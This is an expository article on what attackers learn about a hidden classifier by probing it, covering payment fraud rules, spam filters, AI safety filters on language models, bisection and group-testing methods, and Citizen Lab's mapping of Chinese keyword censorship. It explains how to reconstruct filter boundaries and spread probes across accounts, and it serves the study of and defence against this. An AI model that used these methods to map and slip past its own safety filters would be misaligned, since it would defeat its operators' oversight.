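# What an attacker learns about a classifier from pass-or-fail answers and from stated reasons

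## Classifiers, probes and the kinds of answer they return

A classifier is a rule, or a model trained on examples, that sorts things into classes. Many everyday classifiers have two classes, accepted and rejected, and decide which requests go through. A payment check allows or blocks a card charge. A spam filter delivers a message or diverts it. An AI safety filter checks what a user sends to a language model, or what the model writes back, and stops the exchange if the content breaks the provider's policy. Operators usually keep the workings private, because anyone who knew exactly where the boundary between accepted and rejected lay could stay just on the accepted side. But the classifier still has to give answers, and these depend on its workings. Gaikwad (2026) points out in *Information Design Against Gaming and Learning Adversaries* that each answered request is one observation about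 the boundary, and that an attacker who collects enough observations can reconstruct it.

The number of probes an attacker needs depends on what each answer contains. "Transfer declined" and "Transfer declined: your daily limit is 500" are both rejections, but a sender who gets the second message doesn't need to probe for the limit.

### Rules, parameters and thresholds

Stripe's *Fraud prevention rules*, a guide to the online payments company's fraud screening product, Radar, explains that merchants write their own rules by combining an action, an attribute of the payment, an operator and a value. One example rule sends every prepaid card payment above 1,000 US dollars to manual review. The rule is the whole statement, and the number 1,000 is a parameter, which the merchant can change without changing the rest of the rule. Here the parameter is also a threshold, the value at which the verdict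 changes, so a prepaid payment of 1,001 dollars goes to review but one of exactly 1,000 does not.

A classifier's parameters can include weights as well as thresholds. SpamAssassin, an open-source spam filter, runs a long list of tests on each message, and every test has a weight. Apache SpamAssassin's *Adjusting Rule Scores* explains that the filter adds up the weights of all the tests that match and marks the message as spam if the total reaches a threshold, 5.0 by default. A message that matches tests worth 2.0, 1.5 and 1.2 points has a total of 4.7 and passes. If it also matches a test worth 0.3, the total is 5.0 and it fails. This rule is harder to work out from outside than the payment rule, because whether any one property changes the result depends on everything else in the message.

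Trained models go further in the same direction. According to Stripe's *Transaction risk prevention*, Radar's models weigh hundreds of risk factors and can give each payment a score from 0 to 99. By default, a score of 65 or more means elevated risk and 75 or more means high risk, and Radar blocks high-risk payments. The thresholds are two plain numbers, but the score comes from a model whose parameters no person wrote by hand.

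### The attacker and the probe budget

The attacker is an outsider who sends requests, called probes, to learn from the classifier's answers. In *'Security Theater'*, Sethi, Kantardzic and Ryu (2018) describe the attacker's knowledge, goal and access. The attacker knows the number, type and range of the features, which are the properties of a request that the classifier examines, but does not know the type of classifier or its training data. The goal is to get the classifier to pass malicious requests as legitimate. The attacker has the same access as an ordinary client and can send a limited number of probes without detection. Because probes travel through the same channel as other requests, the operator may be unable to tell them apart.

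The assumption that the attacker knows the features is the weakest of these. Sethi and Kantardzic (2017), in *Data Driven Exploratory Attacks on Black Box Classifiers in Adversarial Domains*, defend it by saying that attackers can read published case studies or make an educated guess. This is plausible for spam, where the features could be the words in any English dictionary. They also describe a test that separates people from bots by mouse speed and click time. An attacker guesses that click time matters, tries values across the normal range of human reaction times, and watches which ones pass. This works when there are only two features and one is obvious. The assumption is harder to defend for a payment model that uses data from a network of businesses, because the attacker can neither see nor set much of that data. Whether the attacker knows the features therefore has to be stated case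 by case.

The probe budget runs out when the attacker runs out of money, hits a limit on requests, or loses access. An attacker can get around a per-account limit by using many accounts. Gaikwad cites a case from February 2026 in which Anthropic, the developer of the language model Claude, attributed about sixteen million exchanges to three competing laboratories. The exchanges were spread over some 24,000 fraudulent accounts, an average of fewer than 700 per account. The laboratories were copying the model's abilities, not mapping a filter, but an attacker could spread probes across accounts in the same way.

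Attackers also differ in how much they need to learn. Exact recovery means learning the classifier's parameters, except for differences that don't affect any verdict. For example, if an operator doubled every weight in a spam filter and its threshold, the verdicts would stay the same, so an attacker couldn't detect the change from them. Evasion means finding a request that serves the attacker's purpose and gets accepted, whether or not the attacker works out the rule. Evasion can be far easier. Sethi and Kantardzic note that an evader needs only a region of requests that pass, not a perfect copy of the classifier.

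The standard vocabulary for describing an attacker's access and knowledge comes from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology. In *Adversarial Machine Learning*, Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues (2025) define query access as the ability to submit inputs and receive predictions. A white-box attacker has full knowledge of the system, a black-box attacker has little or none beyond query access, and a gray-box attacker falls between, for instance by knowing the features but not the parameters. These labels describe what the attacker knows at the outset, not what the system later reveals. In *SoK*, a review of 25 studies, Oksuz, Halimi and Ayday (2026) object that researchers have used "black-box" for a service that returns only a label, for one that also returns a nearby request with a different outcome, and for one that returns the model's full gradient (a list of how strongly each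 feature pushes the result at that point). They propose recording the attacker's knowledge of the model separately from what the interface discloses. This seems clearly right, because an operator chooses what the interface discloses but may not control what the attacker already knows.

### Neither data theft nor a break-in

Querying a classifier to learn how it decides is easy to confuse with querying it to learn about the people whose records it was trained on. Vassilev and colleagues list several attacks of the second kind, including membership inference, which works out whether a particular record was in the training set, reconstruction of the records themselves, and property inference, which recovers facts about the data as a whole, such as the share of records with some sensitive attribute. Both kinds of attacker can have the same access, but the remedies differ. Differential privacy,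 a technique that limits how much any output can depend on one person's record, gives no guarantee against an attacker who wants the model. An attacker may also want to find the limits in a hand-written payment rule, which may have no training data to steal.

Probing is also different from breaking into the system. An attacker who copies the configuration file off the server doesn't need to probe. In model extraction, an attacker copies a model by using its answers. *Informationally Compressive Anonymization* (2026) states the usual assumption that this attacker can query the deployed model but has no privileged access to the model file or the training environment. *A Systematic Survey of Model Extraction Attacks and Defenses* (2025) separates attacks through queries from side-channel attacks, which exploit unintended leaks from the physical or computational implementation. Vassilev and colleagues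 leave attacks on the hosting platform to ordinary cybersecurity. Encryption and access control help against those attacks but do little against probing, because each probe is a request the system is built to answer.

### A transfer with ten hidden limits

A small invented case allows an exact comparison of answers. A bank's classifier examines ten quantities in each transfer, such as the amount or the number of transfers from the account that day. The transfer passes only if all ten quantities are at or below their limits. Each limit is a whole number from 1 to 1,024, and the bank keeps all ten hidden. The attacker knows the form of the rule and the range of the limits, and can set each quantity to any whole number in that range. A transfer with every quantity at 1 gives the attacker a safe starting point, since no limit is lower than 1 and the transfer always passes.

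This system is easier to attack than most real ones because the attacker knows the features, the limits do not interact, and the same transfer always gets the same verdict. The attacker has to find only ten numbers, and how many probes that takes depends on which kind of answer the bank chooses to return.

### Answers in order of content

Suppose the limit on quantity 3 is 612 and the limit on quantity 7 is 75. The attacker sends a transfer with quantity 3 at 700, quantity 7 at 90 and every other quantity at 1. The bank rejects the transfer. Here are eight ways the bank could reply.

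| Kind of answer | Sample message |
|---|---|
| No visible answer | (none; the screen shows "Request received" whatever the verdict) |
| Accepted or rejected | "Transfer declined." |
| Broad category | "Transfer declined: account limits." |
| Name of one failed rule | "Transfer declined: quantity 3 is too high." |
| Names of all failed rules | "Transfer declined: quantities 3 and 7 are too high." |
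| The limit itself | "Transfer declined: quantity 3 is 700 and the limit is 612." |
| A score | "Transfer declined: total excess over limits is 103." |
| A counterfactual | "Transfer declined. With quantity 3 at 612 and quantity 7 at 75 it would have passed." |

Boolean feedback contains only the verdict. Reason-bearing feedback also contains some of the reason for it, such as the failed rule, the value at fault or a change that would help. A score is a number returned with the verdict. In the table it is the sum of the two overshoots, 88 and 15, but in a trained model it is more often the model's confidence. A counterfactual explains the verdict by giving a nearby request that would have received the other one.

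Only part of the order is strict. One answer contains at least as much information as another if the attacker could work out the second from the first. An attacker can work out the category from the names of all the failed rules, and the verdict from the category. But the message that discloses the limit of 612 contains nothing about quantity 7, and the message that names both quantities contains no limit, so neither can be worked out from the other. The total of 103 differs from both because it names no rule. Further down the table the ranking is a rough guide, and a particular score can be more or less useful to an attacker than a particular counterfactual.

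Real systems give answers all along this range, sometimes several kinds at once. Apache SpamAssassin's *What does X-Spam-Status mean ?* reproduces a header line that the filter added to one message, with the verdict (spam), the total (21.6), the level required (4.0 on that installation) and the names of all fifteen tests that matched. Stripe's decline codes for card payments range from a generic decline to codes for a wrong postal code or insufficient funds. Anthropic's *Handle streaming refusals*, a page for developers who build on Claude, shows an AI safety filter's refusal with a broad category, "cyber", and a one-line explanation. In an earlier version of that page, Anthropic specified a refusal with no further message, so the same kind of filter has moved from Boolean feedback to a category.

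An operator can also answer "review needed" instead of deciding. How much an attacker learns from that answer depends on when the operator gives it. Gaikwad compares two fraud filters that each send 30% of ordinary payments to review. One picks them at random, so an attacker learns nothing about the threshold from a review. The other picks the payments closest to the threshold, so an attacker whose payment is sent to review learns that it is near the threshold. Gaikwad proves that an attacker cannot reproduce either filter's answers by processing the other's.

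### Who sees the answer, and what silence gives away

An attacker learns from the answer that reaches them, which may be much less detailed than the one the system produces. Stripe can give a merchant the risk score and the reason for a block, but it tells merchants to show the customer a generic decline when a payment is declined for suspected fraud or because the card is lost or stolen. Someone trying a stolen card should then see the same message as someone whose bank declined for an unknown reason. SpamAssassin's detailed header goes to the recipient with the message, so the spammer normally doesn't see it unless they also control a mailbox behind the same filter.

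Withholding the message often doesn't hide the verdict. The sender of a transfer can check whether the money arrived, and someone who posts a comment can look for it from another account. Sethi and colleagues call this "tacit Accept/Reject feedback" and give the example of a spam filter that marks messages as spam without explaining why. Sethi and Kantardzic show that an attacker can learn from this feedback alone which words affect the verdict, for instance when two emails differ only in the word "Sale" and the filter flags only the one that contains it. A filter that sends no message therefore usually belongs in the second row of the table, with "Transfer declined."

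To hide an answer completely, an operator has to hide the verdict's effect as well as the verdict, and most services cannot do that for long. If a payment never arrives, the sender can tell it was rejected, whatever the screen showed. An operator can often make the effect slow or ambiguous, for example by holding a request for human review. Gaikwad's model treats a review queue, a demand for more documents and an instruction to retry later as the same event because the sender gets no verdict in any of them, though an honest customer would probably see them as different.

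## What there is to learn, and how much one answer can reveal

### Four goals

An attacker probing the bank's transfer system could want any of four things. Exact recovery would give them the ten limits. A perfect copy is any program that gives the bank's verdict on every possible transfer, however it works inside. An approximate copy gives the bank's verdict on most of the transfers that people send. Local knowledge covers only the boundary near one request, such as how far quantity 3 can rise once the attacker has fixed the other nine quantities.

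For the bank, exact recovery and a perfect copy are almost equivalent, because someone with a perfect copy can query it offline for free until they have all ten limits. *High Accuracy and High Fidelity Extraction of Neural Networks* (Jagielski, Carlini and colleagues, 2019) measures an approximate copy by its fidelity, the share of requests on which it agrees with the original, and distinguishes this from accuracy, the share on which it is correct. Fidelity matters more to a spammer, because a copy that corrected the filter's mistakes would be more accurate but would no longer show which spam gets through.

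A copy of a classifier can agree with the original on nearly every request and still be useless to an attacker. For example, a classifier might accept exactly one string of 20 binary digits and reject the other 1,048,575. Angluin (1988) proves in *Queries and Concept Learning* that a learner may need 1,048,575 queries to identify such a string. A learner who only wants to be approximately right, with high probability, needs a number of random examples that grows in proportion to the string's length. But that learner may simply have guessed a string that wasn't among the examples. The copy would still agree with the original on nearly every request, because nearly every request fails, without helping an attacker find the one that passes.

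Neural networks show the same gap. Jagielski and colleagues construct small networks that return zero on all but a tiny fraction of inputs. If three 8-bit pixels must each have the right value, that fraction is one in 256 × 256 × 256, or about one in 16.8 million. In the worst case, an attacker needs on the order of 16.8 million queries to find it, even when the network returns its raw numbers. A copy that always returned zero would have almost perfect fidelity. Copies of ordinary trained networks, by contrast, fall well short of perfect fidelity. *Beyond Slow Signs in High-fidelity Model Extraction* (2024) cites an experiment in which the attacker had all the training data and settings, and the copy still reached at most 93.4% fidelity, because training both networks involved some randomness.

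Local knowledge usually takes the fewest queries to get of the four kinds. In the bank's case, the attacker has to find only one number between 1 and 1,024 instead of ten such numbers.

### Parameters that no probe can reveal

Suppose a filter counts two suspicious features in a message, a and b, and rejects the message if 2a + 3b is at least 12. Doubling all three numbers, as in the earlier spam filter example, gives 4a + 6b and a threshold of 24, which rejects exactly the same messages. The attacker can therefore hope to learn only two ratios from the filter's three parameters: b counts 1.5 times as much as a, and the threshold is six times the weight of a.

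Even the ratios can't be determined exactly if a and b are counts. The total 2a + 3b is then always a whole number, so a threshold of 11.5 gives the same verdicts as 12. Changing the weight of a from 2 to 2.1 also leaves every verdict the same. An attacker can therefore only narrow each ratio to a range. This does little to protect the operator, because an attacker who wants to predict verdicts doesn't need to detect differences that affect none of them.

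Neural networks have many more of these invisible changes. Jagielski and colleagues consider networks built from a common kind of neuron, which outputs its input if positive and zero otherwise. An engineer could multiply everything going into one neuron by a positive number and divide everything coming out by the same number, reorder the neurons in a layer, or add a neuron that never contributes, and the outputs would stay the same. They therefore call literal recovery of a network's weights a strawman. The most an attacker can do from outside is find a network that behaves identically. They also prove that confirming success is hard. Even with both sets of weights, checking whether two networks always agree is NP-hard, meaning nobody knows a method that is fast in every case.

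### The candidate set

At any point in an attack, the attacker's knowledge is the set of rules and parameter values that fit every answer so far. This is called the candidate set, or the version space in learning theory. *An Optimal Mastermind Strategy* (Koyama and Lai, 1993) defines it for a guessing game as all the codes that would have produced exactly the hints received. The true code is always in the set, and the player tries to eliminate the rest.

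Suppose the attacker wants to find the bank's limit on quantity 3, which is 612, and keeps the other nine quantities at 1 so that they can't cause a rejection. Three probes might go like this.

| Quantity 3 in the probe | Verdict | Limits still possible | Candidates left |
|---|---|---|---|
| (before any probe) | | 1 to 1,024 | 1,024 |
| 700 | rejected | 1 to 699 | 699 |
| 600 | accepted | 600 to 699 | 100 |
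| 650 | rejected | 600 to 649 | 50 |

The attacker would learn nothing from a fourth probe at 500, because it would pass under all 50 remaining candidates. An attacker learns from a probe only if it would pass under some of the remaining candidates and fail under others.

The same method can measure how much each of the bank's possible answers reveals. For the earlier transfer, with quantity 3 at 700 and quantity 7 at 90, there are initially 1,048,576 possible pairs of limits on those two quantities. A bare "Transfer declined" rules out only the pairs in which both limits are high enough to allow the transfer, and leaves 744,701, or 71%. If the bank names both failed rules, 62,211 pairs remain, about 6%. If it discloses that the limit on quantity 3 is 612, 1,024 remain. Giving the score, a total excess of 103, also leaves 1,024 pairs, but a different set. The disclosed limit tells the attacker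 one of the two numbers, while the score gives neither for certain but lets the attacker work out either limit once the other is known.

The size of the set is therefore only part of what matters. For secrecy, Vidal and Ferry (2026), in *Trustworthy Machine Learning through the Lens of Combinatorial Optimization*, require that the space of feasible reconstructions stay "sufficiently large or uninformative". If a million candidates all agree about the attacker's next transfer, having that many doesn't protect the bank from that transfer.

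### A floor on the number of probes

Suppose N candidates remain and every answer is one of k possible answers. After one probe the attacker has seen one of k answers, after two probes one of k × k sequences of answers, and after m probes one of $k^m$. If two candidates would have produced the same sequence, the attacker can't tell them apart. So an attacker who wants to be sure of singling out the true candidate, whichever it is, needs at least as many sequences as candidates:

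$$k^m \ge N, \quad \text{or} \quad m \ge \frac{\log N}{\log k}$$

Choosing each probe in light of the earlier answers doesn't get around this, because the answers so far settle which probe comes next.

Each of the bank's ten limits can take 1,024 values, so there are $1{,}024^{10} = 2^{100}$ candidates. With Boolean feedback, k is 2 and the floor is 100 probes. If the bank names one failed rule, there are 11 possible answers (accepted, or one of ten names) and the floor falls to 29. If it names all the failed rules, each of the ten rules is either listed or not, which gives 1,024 possible answers and a floor of 10.

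*On Multistage Learning a Hidden Hypergraph* (2016) applies the same count to yes-or-no tests in a problem that resembles a word filter. Suppose a filter rejects any message that contains both words of a forbidden pair, and there are two such pairs in a vocabulary of 1,000 words. About 125 billion filters fit that description, so the floor is 37 probes. The paper also proves that, for this problem, a good strategy needs barely more probes than the floor when the vocabulary is very large.

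At the other extreme, when an answer contains precise numbers, so many answers are possible that the minimum number of probes implied by the count falls to one. One probe can be enough in practice, too. Vidal and Ferry describe a result by Otto and colleagues that a single counterfactual can reveal every parameter of a linear classifier, provided that the system picks the counterfactual by ordinary straight-line distance.

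### What one answer is worth in bits

The counting bound describes the best case, in which the possible answers divide the candidates evenly at every step. Most probes divide them less evenly and so reveal less, and entropy is the usual measure of how much an answer reveals.

A bit is the information in an answer that halves the equally likely possibilities. More generally, an answer that had probability p is worth $\log_2(1/p)$ bits, so the attacker learns a lot from a surprise and very little from an answer that was almost certain anyway. The entropy of an answer is the average of this over everything the answer could turn out to be:

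$$H = \sum p \log_2 \frac{1}{p}$$

In *An axiomatization of information flow measures*, Alvim, Chatzikokolakis and colleagues (2019) interpret entropy as the average number of yes-or-no questions someone needs to identify a secret if each question splits the remaining probability as nearly in half as possible.

If a probe has an even chance of passing, either verdict gives the attacker 1 bit of information. If the chance of passing is 1 in 1,000, a pass gives 9.97 bits, but passes are so rare that they add only 0.00997 bits to the average. A rejection happens almost every time but gives only 0.00144 bits. The average is about 0.011 bits per probe, so an attacker would need about 88 such probes to learn as much as from one with an even chance of passing.

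These probabilities describe the attacker's uncertainty, not the classifier's overall pass rate. Even if a bank rejects only 1 in 1,000 of its customers' transfers, an attacker can learn a full bit per probe by choosing transfers that half the remaining candidates would reject.

Lecture slides for the course *ORIE 4742* use a game to show how information adds up when one answer is much more likely than the other. One player hides a submarine in one of 64 squares, and the other fires at one square per turn. A miss on the first shot gives 0.0227 bits. After 32 misses the shooter has ruled out half the board and has 1 bit in total, and after 48 misses 2 bits. In the slides' example, the 49th shot hits. The chance of that was 1 in 16, so the hit gives 4 bits and brings the total to 6, the number needed to identify one square in 64. A player who could ask about half the remaining squares at a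 time would get the same 6 bits in six questions.

### Mastermind

The board game Mastermind lets us compare the floor on the number of guesses with the number actually needed, because people have worked out its best strategies by computer. One player hides a row of four pegs, each in one of six colors, which allows 1,296 codes. The other player guesses a row and hears how many pegs have the right color in the right place (black hits) and how many more have a right color in the wrong place (white hits). Fourteen answers are possible.

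Two guesses allow 14 × 14 = 196 sequences of answers, too few to distinguish 1,296 codes, and three allow 2,744. The guesser therefore needs at least three guesses to be sure of the code. Knuth (1976), in *The Computer as Master Mind*, gives a strategy with which the guesser always knows the code by the fourth guess and names it by the fifth. Koyama and Lai note that every strategy needs at least five guesses to name the code in the worst case, so no strategy can guarantee that the guesser will know it after three. They also found by exhaustive search that the best possible average is 4.340 guesses.

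The floor cannot be reached because the fourteen answers are far from equally likely. Koyama and Lai's best opening guess, which has two pegs of one color and one each of two others, splits the codes into groups of 1 to 276, whereas an even split would put about 93 in each. Based on these group sizes, the first answer gives about 3.0 bits on average, compared with a maximum of 3.8 if all fourteen answers were equally likely.

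In a typical game that Knuth describes, the candidates shrink from 1,296 to 256, then 44, then 7, then 1. The fourth guess is a code that the guesser already knows to be wrong, because guessing any of the seven remaining codes would not distinguish all the others from one another. An attacker is often in the same position, where the most informative probe may be a request that the attacker has no other use for.

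Suppose now that the other player says only "right" or "wrong". Each wrong guess removes a single code, so by Angluin's argument an unlucky guesser needs 1,295 guesses to be sure of the code. The first answer has an entropy of about 0.009 bits. The counting bound for two possible answers is only 11 guesses, less than a hundredth of the number this guesser needs. An operator who treats this lower bound as an estimate can think the system much easier to map than it is.

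This version is slow because a guess at a single code can't split the candidates anywhere near in half. If the guesser could ask any yes-or-no question, such as whether the first peg is red, blue or green, 11 questions would be enough. The bank's limits are ordered, and a probe can split the range at any point, so a pass-or-fail answer from the bank can give a full bit of information, while a "wrong" in Mastermind gives almost none.

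### Bits the attacker cannot use

An attacker who wants to send a transfer with quantity 3 at 400, and knows only that the limit lies between 1 and 1,024, lacks 10 bits of information about it. If a probe at 400 passes, the attacker gains about 0.7 bits, which is enough to send that transfer. The other 9.3 bits would only identify the exact limit.

Alvim and colleagues address this by measuring a leak against the attacker's purpose. They assign a gain to each action the attacker might take, given each possible value of the secret, and measure the threat by the expected gain from the attacker's best action. The probe at 400 barely helps an attacker who gains by naming the limit exactly, but it is decisive for one who gains by getting the transfer through. A count of bits alone would not distinguish these cases, because the answer is the same in both.

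They also warn that entropy can make a secret look safer than it is. For example, a parameter might have a 50% chance of being one particular value and otherwise be spread evenly over $2^{100}$ others. Its entropy is 51 bits, which sounds secure, but an attacker's first guess is right half the time. Hand-written rules are vulnerable to this problem because people like round numbers. If the attacker assumes that a limit between 1 and 1,024 is a multiple of 100, only ten values remain, or 3.3 bits instead of 10. The assumption would fail for a limit of 612, but testing it would take very few probes.

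### From richer answers to faster learning

One version of the claim that attackers learn faster from richer answers is close to trivial. An attacker who receives the name of the failed rule also has the verdict, and can ignore the name and follow any strategy designed for bare verdicts. The richer answer can't raise the number of probes needed. The stronger claim, that it lowers the number, depends on five premises:

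1. The answers depend on the hidden parameters.
2. The answers are true.
3. The rule stays fixed while the attacker probes.
4. The attacker can send any probe.
5. The attacker can compute which candidates each answer rules out.

If all five premises hold, each answer rules out every candidate that would have led to a different answer. A more detailed answer distinguishes more cases, so it rules out at least as many candidates and usually more. However, each premise is open to objection.

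Many stated reasons fail the requirement that answers depend on the hidden parameters. "This request violates our policy" adds nothing if the operator attaches it to every rejection. "Insufficient funds" describes the customer's account and reveals nothing about the fraud rules. In Angluin's hidden-string example, if the learner asks "Is it this string?", a "no" can come with an example on which the guess and the truth differ, but that example can be the guessed string itself, which the learner already had. If the learner asks instead whether the guess covers everything the classifier accepts, the example that comes with a "no" must be the hidden string, so the search ends after one question. The length or detail of a reason is therefore a poor guide to how much an attacker learns from it.

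A false answer can make the attacker rule out the correct limit. If the bank had falsely rejected the probe at 600, the attacker would have eliminated every limit from 600 up, including the real one, and kept searching among the wrong numbers. Operators can exploit this by adding noise or giving false answers. Errors can also be accidental, since many systems compute their explanations separately, after the decision, and Vidal and Ferry caution that such explanations can be misleading or unstable. An attacker who suspects errors can repeat and cross-check probes, so false answers usually slow the attacker's learning without stopping it.

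How much each answer reveals still matters when the rules change, because a deadline makes fast learning more valuable. Operators retrain models and move thresholds, and some of what an attacker has learned then goes out of date. Vidal and Ferry note that the closest counterfactuals are especially fragile under retraining because they sit close to the boundary. Suppose the bank drew new limits every week and an attacker could send 40 probes a week. With Boolean feedback, guaranteed recovery of all ten limits takes at least 100 probes, so the attacker could not be sure of finding them before they changed. With a list of every failed rule, the minimum is 10, so guaranteed recovery within the week would not be ruled out.

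Attackers often can't send the probe they would like to. Angluin gives the example of a learning system that asks an expert to classify X-rays of possible tumors. The system may know which features it wants to vary but be unable to produce a realistic X-ray with those features. Similarly, a fraudster can't set a card's history at will. This restriction limits what attackers can learn, but it also makes detailed answers more useful to them, because those answers can make up for poorly chosen probes. Suppose the attacker can only send quantity 3 at 1,024, the top of its range. A pass-or-fail answer to that probe gives the attacker about 0.011 bits, while an answer that states the bank's limit gives all 10.

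The assumption about computing is the one most likely to fail for large trained models. Angluin points out that keeping an explicit list of the remaining candidates is infeasible for most problems. A list of the bank's $2^{100}$ candidates would not fit on any computer, and the attacker can manage only because ten ranges, one per limit, describe them all. The candidates for a neural network have no such short description. The answers may in principle determine how the network behaves even though nobody can work out what they imply, and Jagielski and colleagues cite a proof that, for some deep networks, common training methods need a number of examples that grows exponentially with the number of layers. A stated reason can spare the attacker some of that work, because the operator's system has already done the inference and reports the result. Computing is also less of a barrier than it was.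 Vidal and Ferry report that better algorithms and hardware have together made leading solvers for one broad class of hard optimization problems between a thousand and a million times faster since the early 2000s.

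## Learning from pass-or-fail answers alone

### Bisection

An attacker who gets only verdicts can still find a limit quickly by testing the middle of the remaining range each time (bisection, or binary search). To find the bank's limit of 612 on quantity 3, the attacker again keeps the other nine quantities at 1 and sends ten transfers.

| Probe | Quantity 3 | Verdict | Limits still possible | Candidates left |
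|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 513 | accepted | 513 to 1,024 | 512 |
| 2 | 769 | rejected | 513 to 768 | 256 |
| 3 | 641 | rejected | 513 to 640 | 128 |
| 4 | 577 | accepted | 577 to 640 | 64 |
| 5 | 609 | accepted | 609 to 640 | 32 |
| 6 | 625 | rejected | 609 to 624 | 16 |
| 7 | 617 | rejected | 609 to 616 | 8 |
| 8 | 613 | rejected | 609 to 612 | 4 |
| 9 | 611 | accepted | 611 to 612 | 2 |
| 10 | 612 | accepted | 612 | 1 |

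Each verdict removes exactly half the candidates, so each probe gives the attacker one bit of information. An attacker who instead raised quantity 3 by 1 each time would need 612 probes to reach the first rejection, and up to 1,023 if the limit were higher.

Choosing limits from a wider range does little to protect the bank. If the limit could be any whole number up to 1,048,576, bisection would take 20 probes instead of 10. Wang and Dughmi (2026), in *On the Sample Complexity of Active Learning with Membership Queries*, compare bisection with passive learning, in which the learner sees verdicts on random requests but can't choose the requests. To place a threshold within a thousandth of its range, bisection needs about 10 examples, while the passive learner needs on the order of 1,000 because few random requests land near the threshold.

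Repeating the search for each of the ten limits takes 100 probes. That equals the floor given earlier, so no strategy that uses only verdicts can guarantee recovering all ten limits with fewer. Raising all the quantities together would be far less efficient. A transfer with all ten at 513 has a 1 in 1,024 chance of passing, because all ten limits must be above 512, so the answer provides only about 0.011 bits of information on average.

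### Boundary points of a linear rule

Bisection also works on rules in which features trade off against one another. The attacker takes one accepted request and one rejected request and tries the request halfway between them. The halfway request then replaces whichever of the two got the same answer, and the attacker repeats the process. Each probe halves the gap, so after 20 probes it is less than a millionth of its original length, and the classifier's boundary still runs through it. The attacker doesn't need to know what form the classifier takes, but must be able to build each halfway request, which is easy with amounts of money and may be impossible with words.

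A linear rule multiplies each feature by a weight, adds the results and compares the total with a threshold. The earlier filter, which rejects a message if 2a + 3b is at least 12, is a linear rule with two features. Suppose a and b are now amounts that can take any value, not counts. The attacker starts with a message that has both at zero, which passes. The attacker then raises only a and finds the boundary at 6, and raises only b and finds it at 4. The weighted total on the boundary equals the threshold, so the threshold is six times the weight of a and four times the weight of b. The attacker can reproduce the rule from these two ratios, without knowing the actual weights or threshold.

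With d features there are d unknown ratios, and each boundary point supplies one equation, so d boundary points are enough if the equations are independent, meaning that none of them follows from the others. Points very close together give almost the same equation, so a small error in either one throws the solution far off. Ten probes locate each point to about a thousandth of the starting gap, so a rule with 50 features takes about 500 probes. The method can't be improved much in general. *Active Learning of General Halfspaces* (Diakonikolas, Kane and Ma, 2025) points out that describing a linear rule to within an error of ε takes on the order of $d \log(1/\varepsilon)$ bits, and each verdict gives at most one bit.

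An attacker can also bisect the possible weights instead of the requests. The algorithm in *Learning Halfspaces With Membership Queries* (2020) encloses the remaining possible weights in a simplex, the equivalent of a triangle in higher dimensions. It finds the longest edge, constructs a request whose pass-or-fail answer shows on which side of that edge's midpoint the true weights lie, and moves one corner of the simplex to the midpoint. Once the simplex is small enough, the algorithm uses its center as the estimate of the weights.

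Both methods rely on the attacker being able to compose probes freely. Wang and Dughmi show how much this matters with an example of n requests arranged along a curve so that, for each request, some linear rule accepts it and rejects all the others. A learner limited to these requests can need about n probes, because each rejection rules out only the request tested. A learner who can also send requests that lie off the curve can bisect, so the number of probes grows only with the logarithm of n. A spammer, who writes the message, is in roughly the second learner's position. Someone testing a batch of stolen cards, whose histories can't be edited, is closer to the first.

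### Word filters as group testing

The mathematics for word filters comes from medical screening. *Group Testing* (Aldridge, Johnson and Scarlett, 2019) traces it to the 1940s, when the US Army was screening recruits for syphilis and Robert Dorfman proposed mixing blood samples from many men and testing the mixture. A negative result clears everyone in the pool, and a positive one means that at least one man is infected. A filter that rejects any message containing a banned word works the same way. If a message passes, none of its words are banned, and if it fails, at least one is.

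If 5 words out of 1,000 are banned, there are about 8.25 trillion possible lists of banned words. Forty-two pass-or-fail answers can distinguish only 4.4 trillion lists, so the attacker needs at least 43 probes to be sure of the list. Testing the words one at a time would take up to 1,000 probes.

An attacker can get close to 43 probes by repeatedly halving the list. A message containing all 1,000 words fails, so the attacker sends 500 of them. A fail means that those 500 include a banned word, and a pass means that the other 500 do, so one probe is enough to choose which half to search next. Repeating this leads to a single banned word after at most ten probes. The attacker then removes that word and starts again with the other 999. Finding all five takes at most 50 probes if the attacker knows that there are five. Otherwise it takes at most 56, because the attacker has to check before each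 round, and once at the end, whether any banned words are left.

Most of the waste is in the early probes of each round. A message with a random half of the vocabulary avoids all five banned words only about once in 32 tries, so the attacker can nearly predict the rejection and learns about 0.2 bits from the verdict. A message of about 130 words would have an even chance of passing. Aldridge and colleagues describe an improvement, due to Hwang, that starts with roughly as many groups as there are banned words. With five groups of 200, the maximum number of probes falls from 56 to 50, even if the attacker doesn't know the exact number of banned words. As the vocabulary grows and banned words become rarer in it, the number of probes gets proportionally closer to the floor. But if banned words make up 36.9% of the vocabulary or more, no method that guarantees the right list beats testing every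 word separately.

### Keyword filters on Chinese platforms

Citizen Lab, a research group at the University of Toronto, has used tests of this kind on filters in daily use. Its *Missing Links* (2023) measured censorship on eight search platforms available in China, including Baidu, Weibo and Microsoft's Bing. On several of them, an empty results page could mean either that the platform had blocked the query or that nothing matched it. The researchers therefore wrote queries that would always return results unless the platform blocked them.

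Many filter rules block a text only if it contains several keywords at once. Citizen Lab's *Censored Contagion* (2020) reports that the messaging service WeChat blocked messages that contained both "Xi Jinping" and "Epidemic Spread" but not messages with only one of them. Ordinary splitting can fail on such a rule, because the two keywords can end up in different halves and both halves then pass.

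Citizen Lab's algorithm gets around this by shortening a blocked text as far as possible while keeping it blocked. For example, a 16-word text might be blocked because it contains both word 5 and word 12. The first 8 words pass, the first 12 fail, and the first 10 and the first 11 pass, so word 12 must be part of the rule. Word 12 passes on its own, so the rule must also include something else. Keeping word 12 in the message, the tester searches the first 11 words in the same way and finds word 5 after four more probes. A final message containing only those two words fails, which confirms the rule. The search takes ten probes, although there are 120 possible pairs.

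In one experiment, the researchers tested the names of 18,863 notable people and found that 1,054 were censored by at least one platform. In a larger one, they joined 505,903 keywords from other Chinese censorship lists into one long text and submitted it to the platforms in pieces. They found 60,774 distinct combinations that triggered censorship. Weibo accepted queries of at most 40 bytes, or about 20 Chinese characters, so each probe could hold only a few keywords, whereas the textbook method uses 500-word messages. The researchers tested each apparent rule twice more over about three hours because the platforms sometimes gave inconsistent answers. Baidu required captchas, but solving one by hand allowed 24 hours of testing. Only Douyin, the Chinese version of TikTok, stopped the larger experiment, by detecting and banning the testers.

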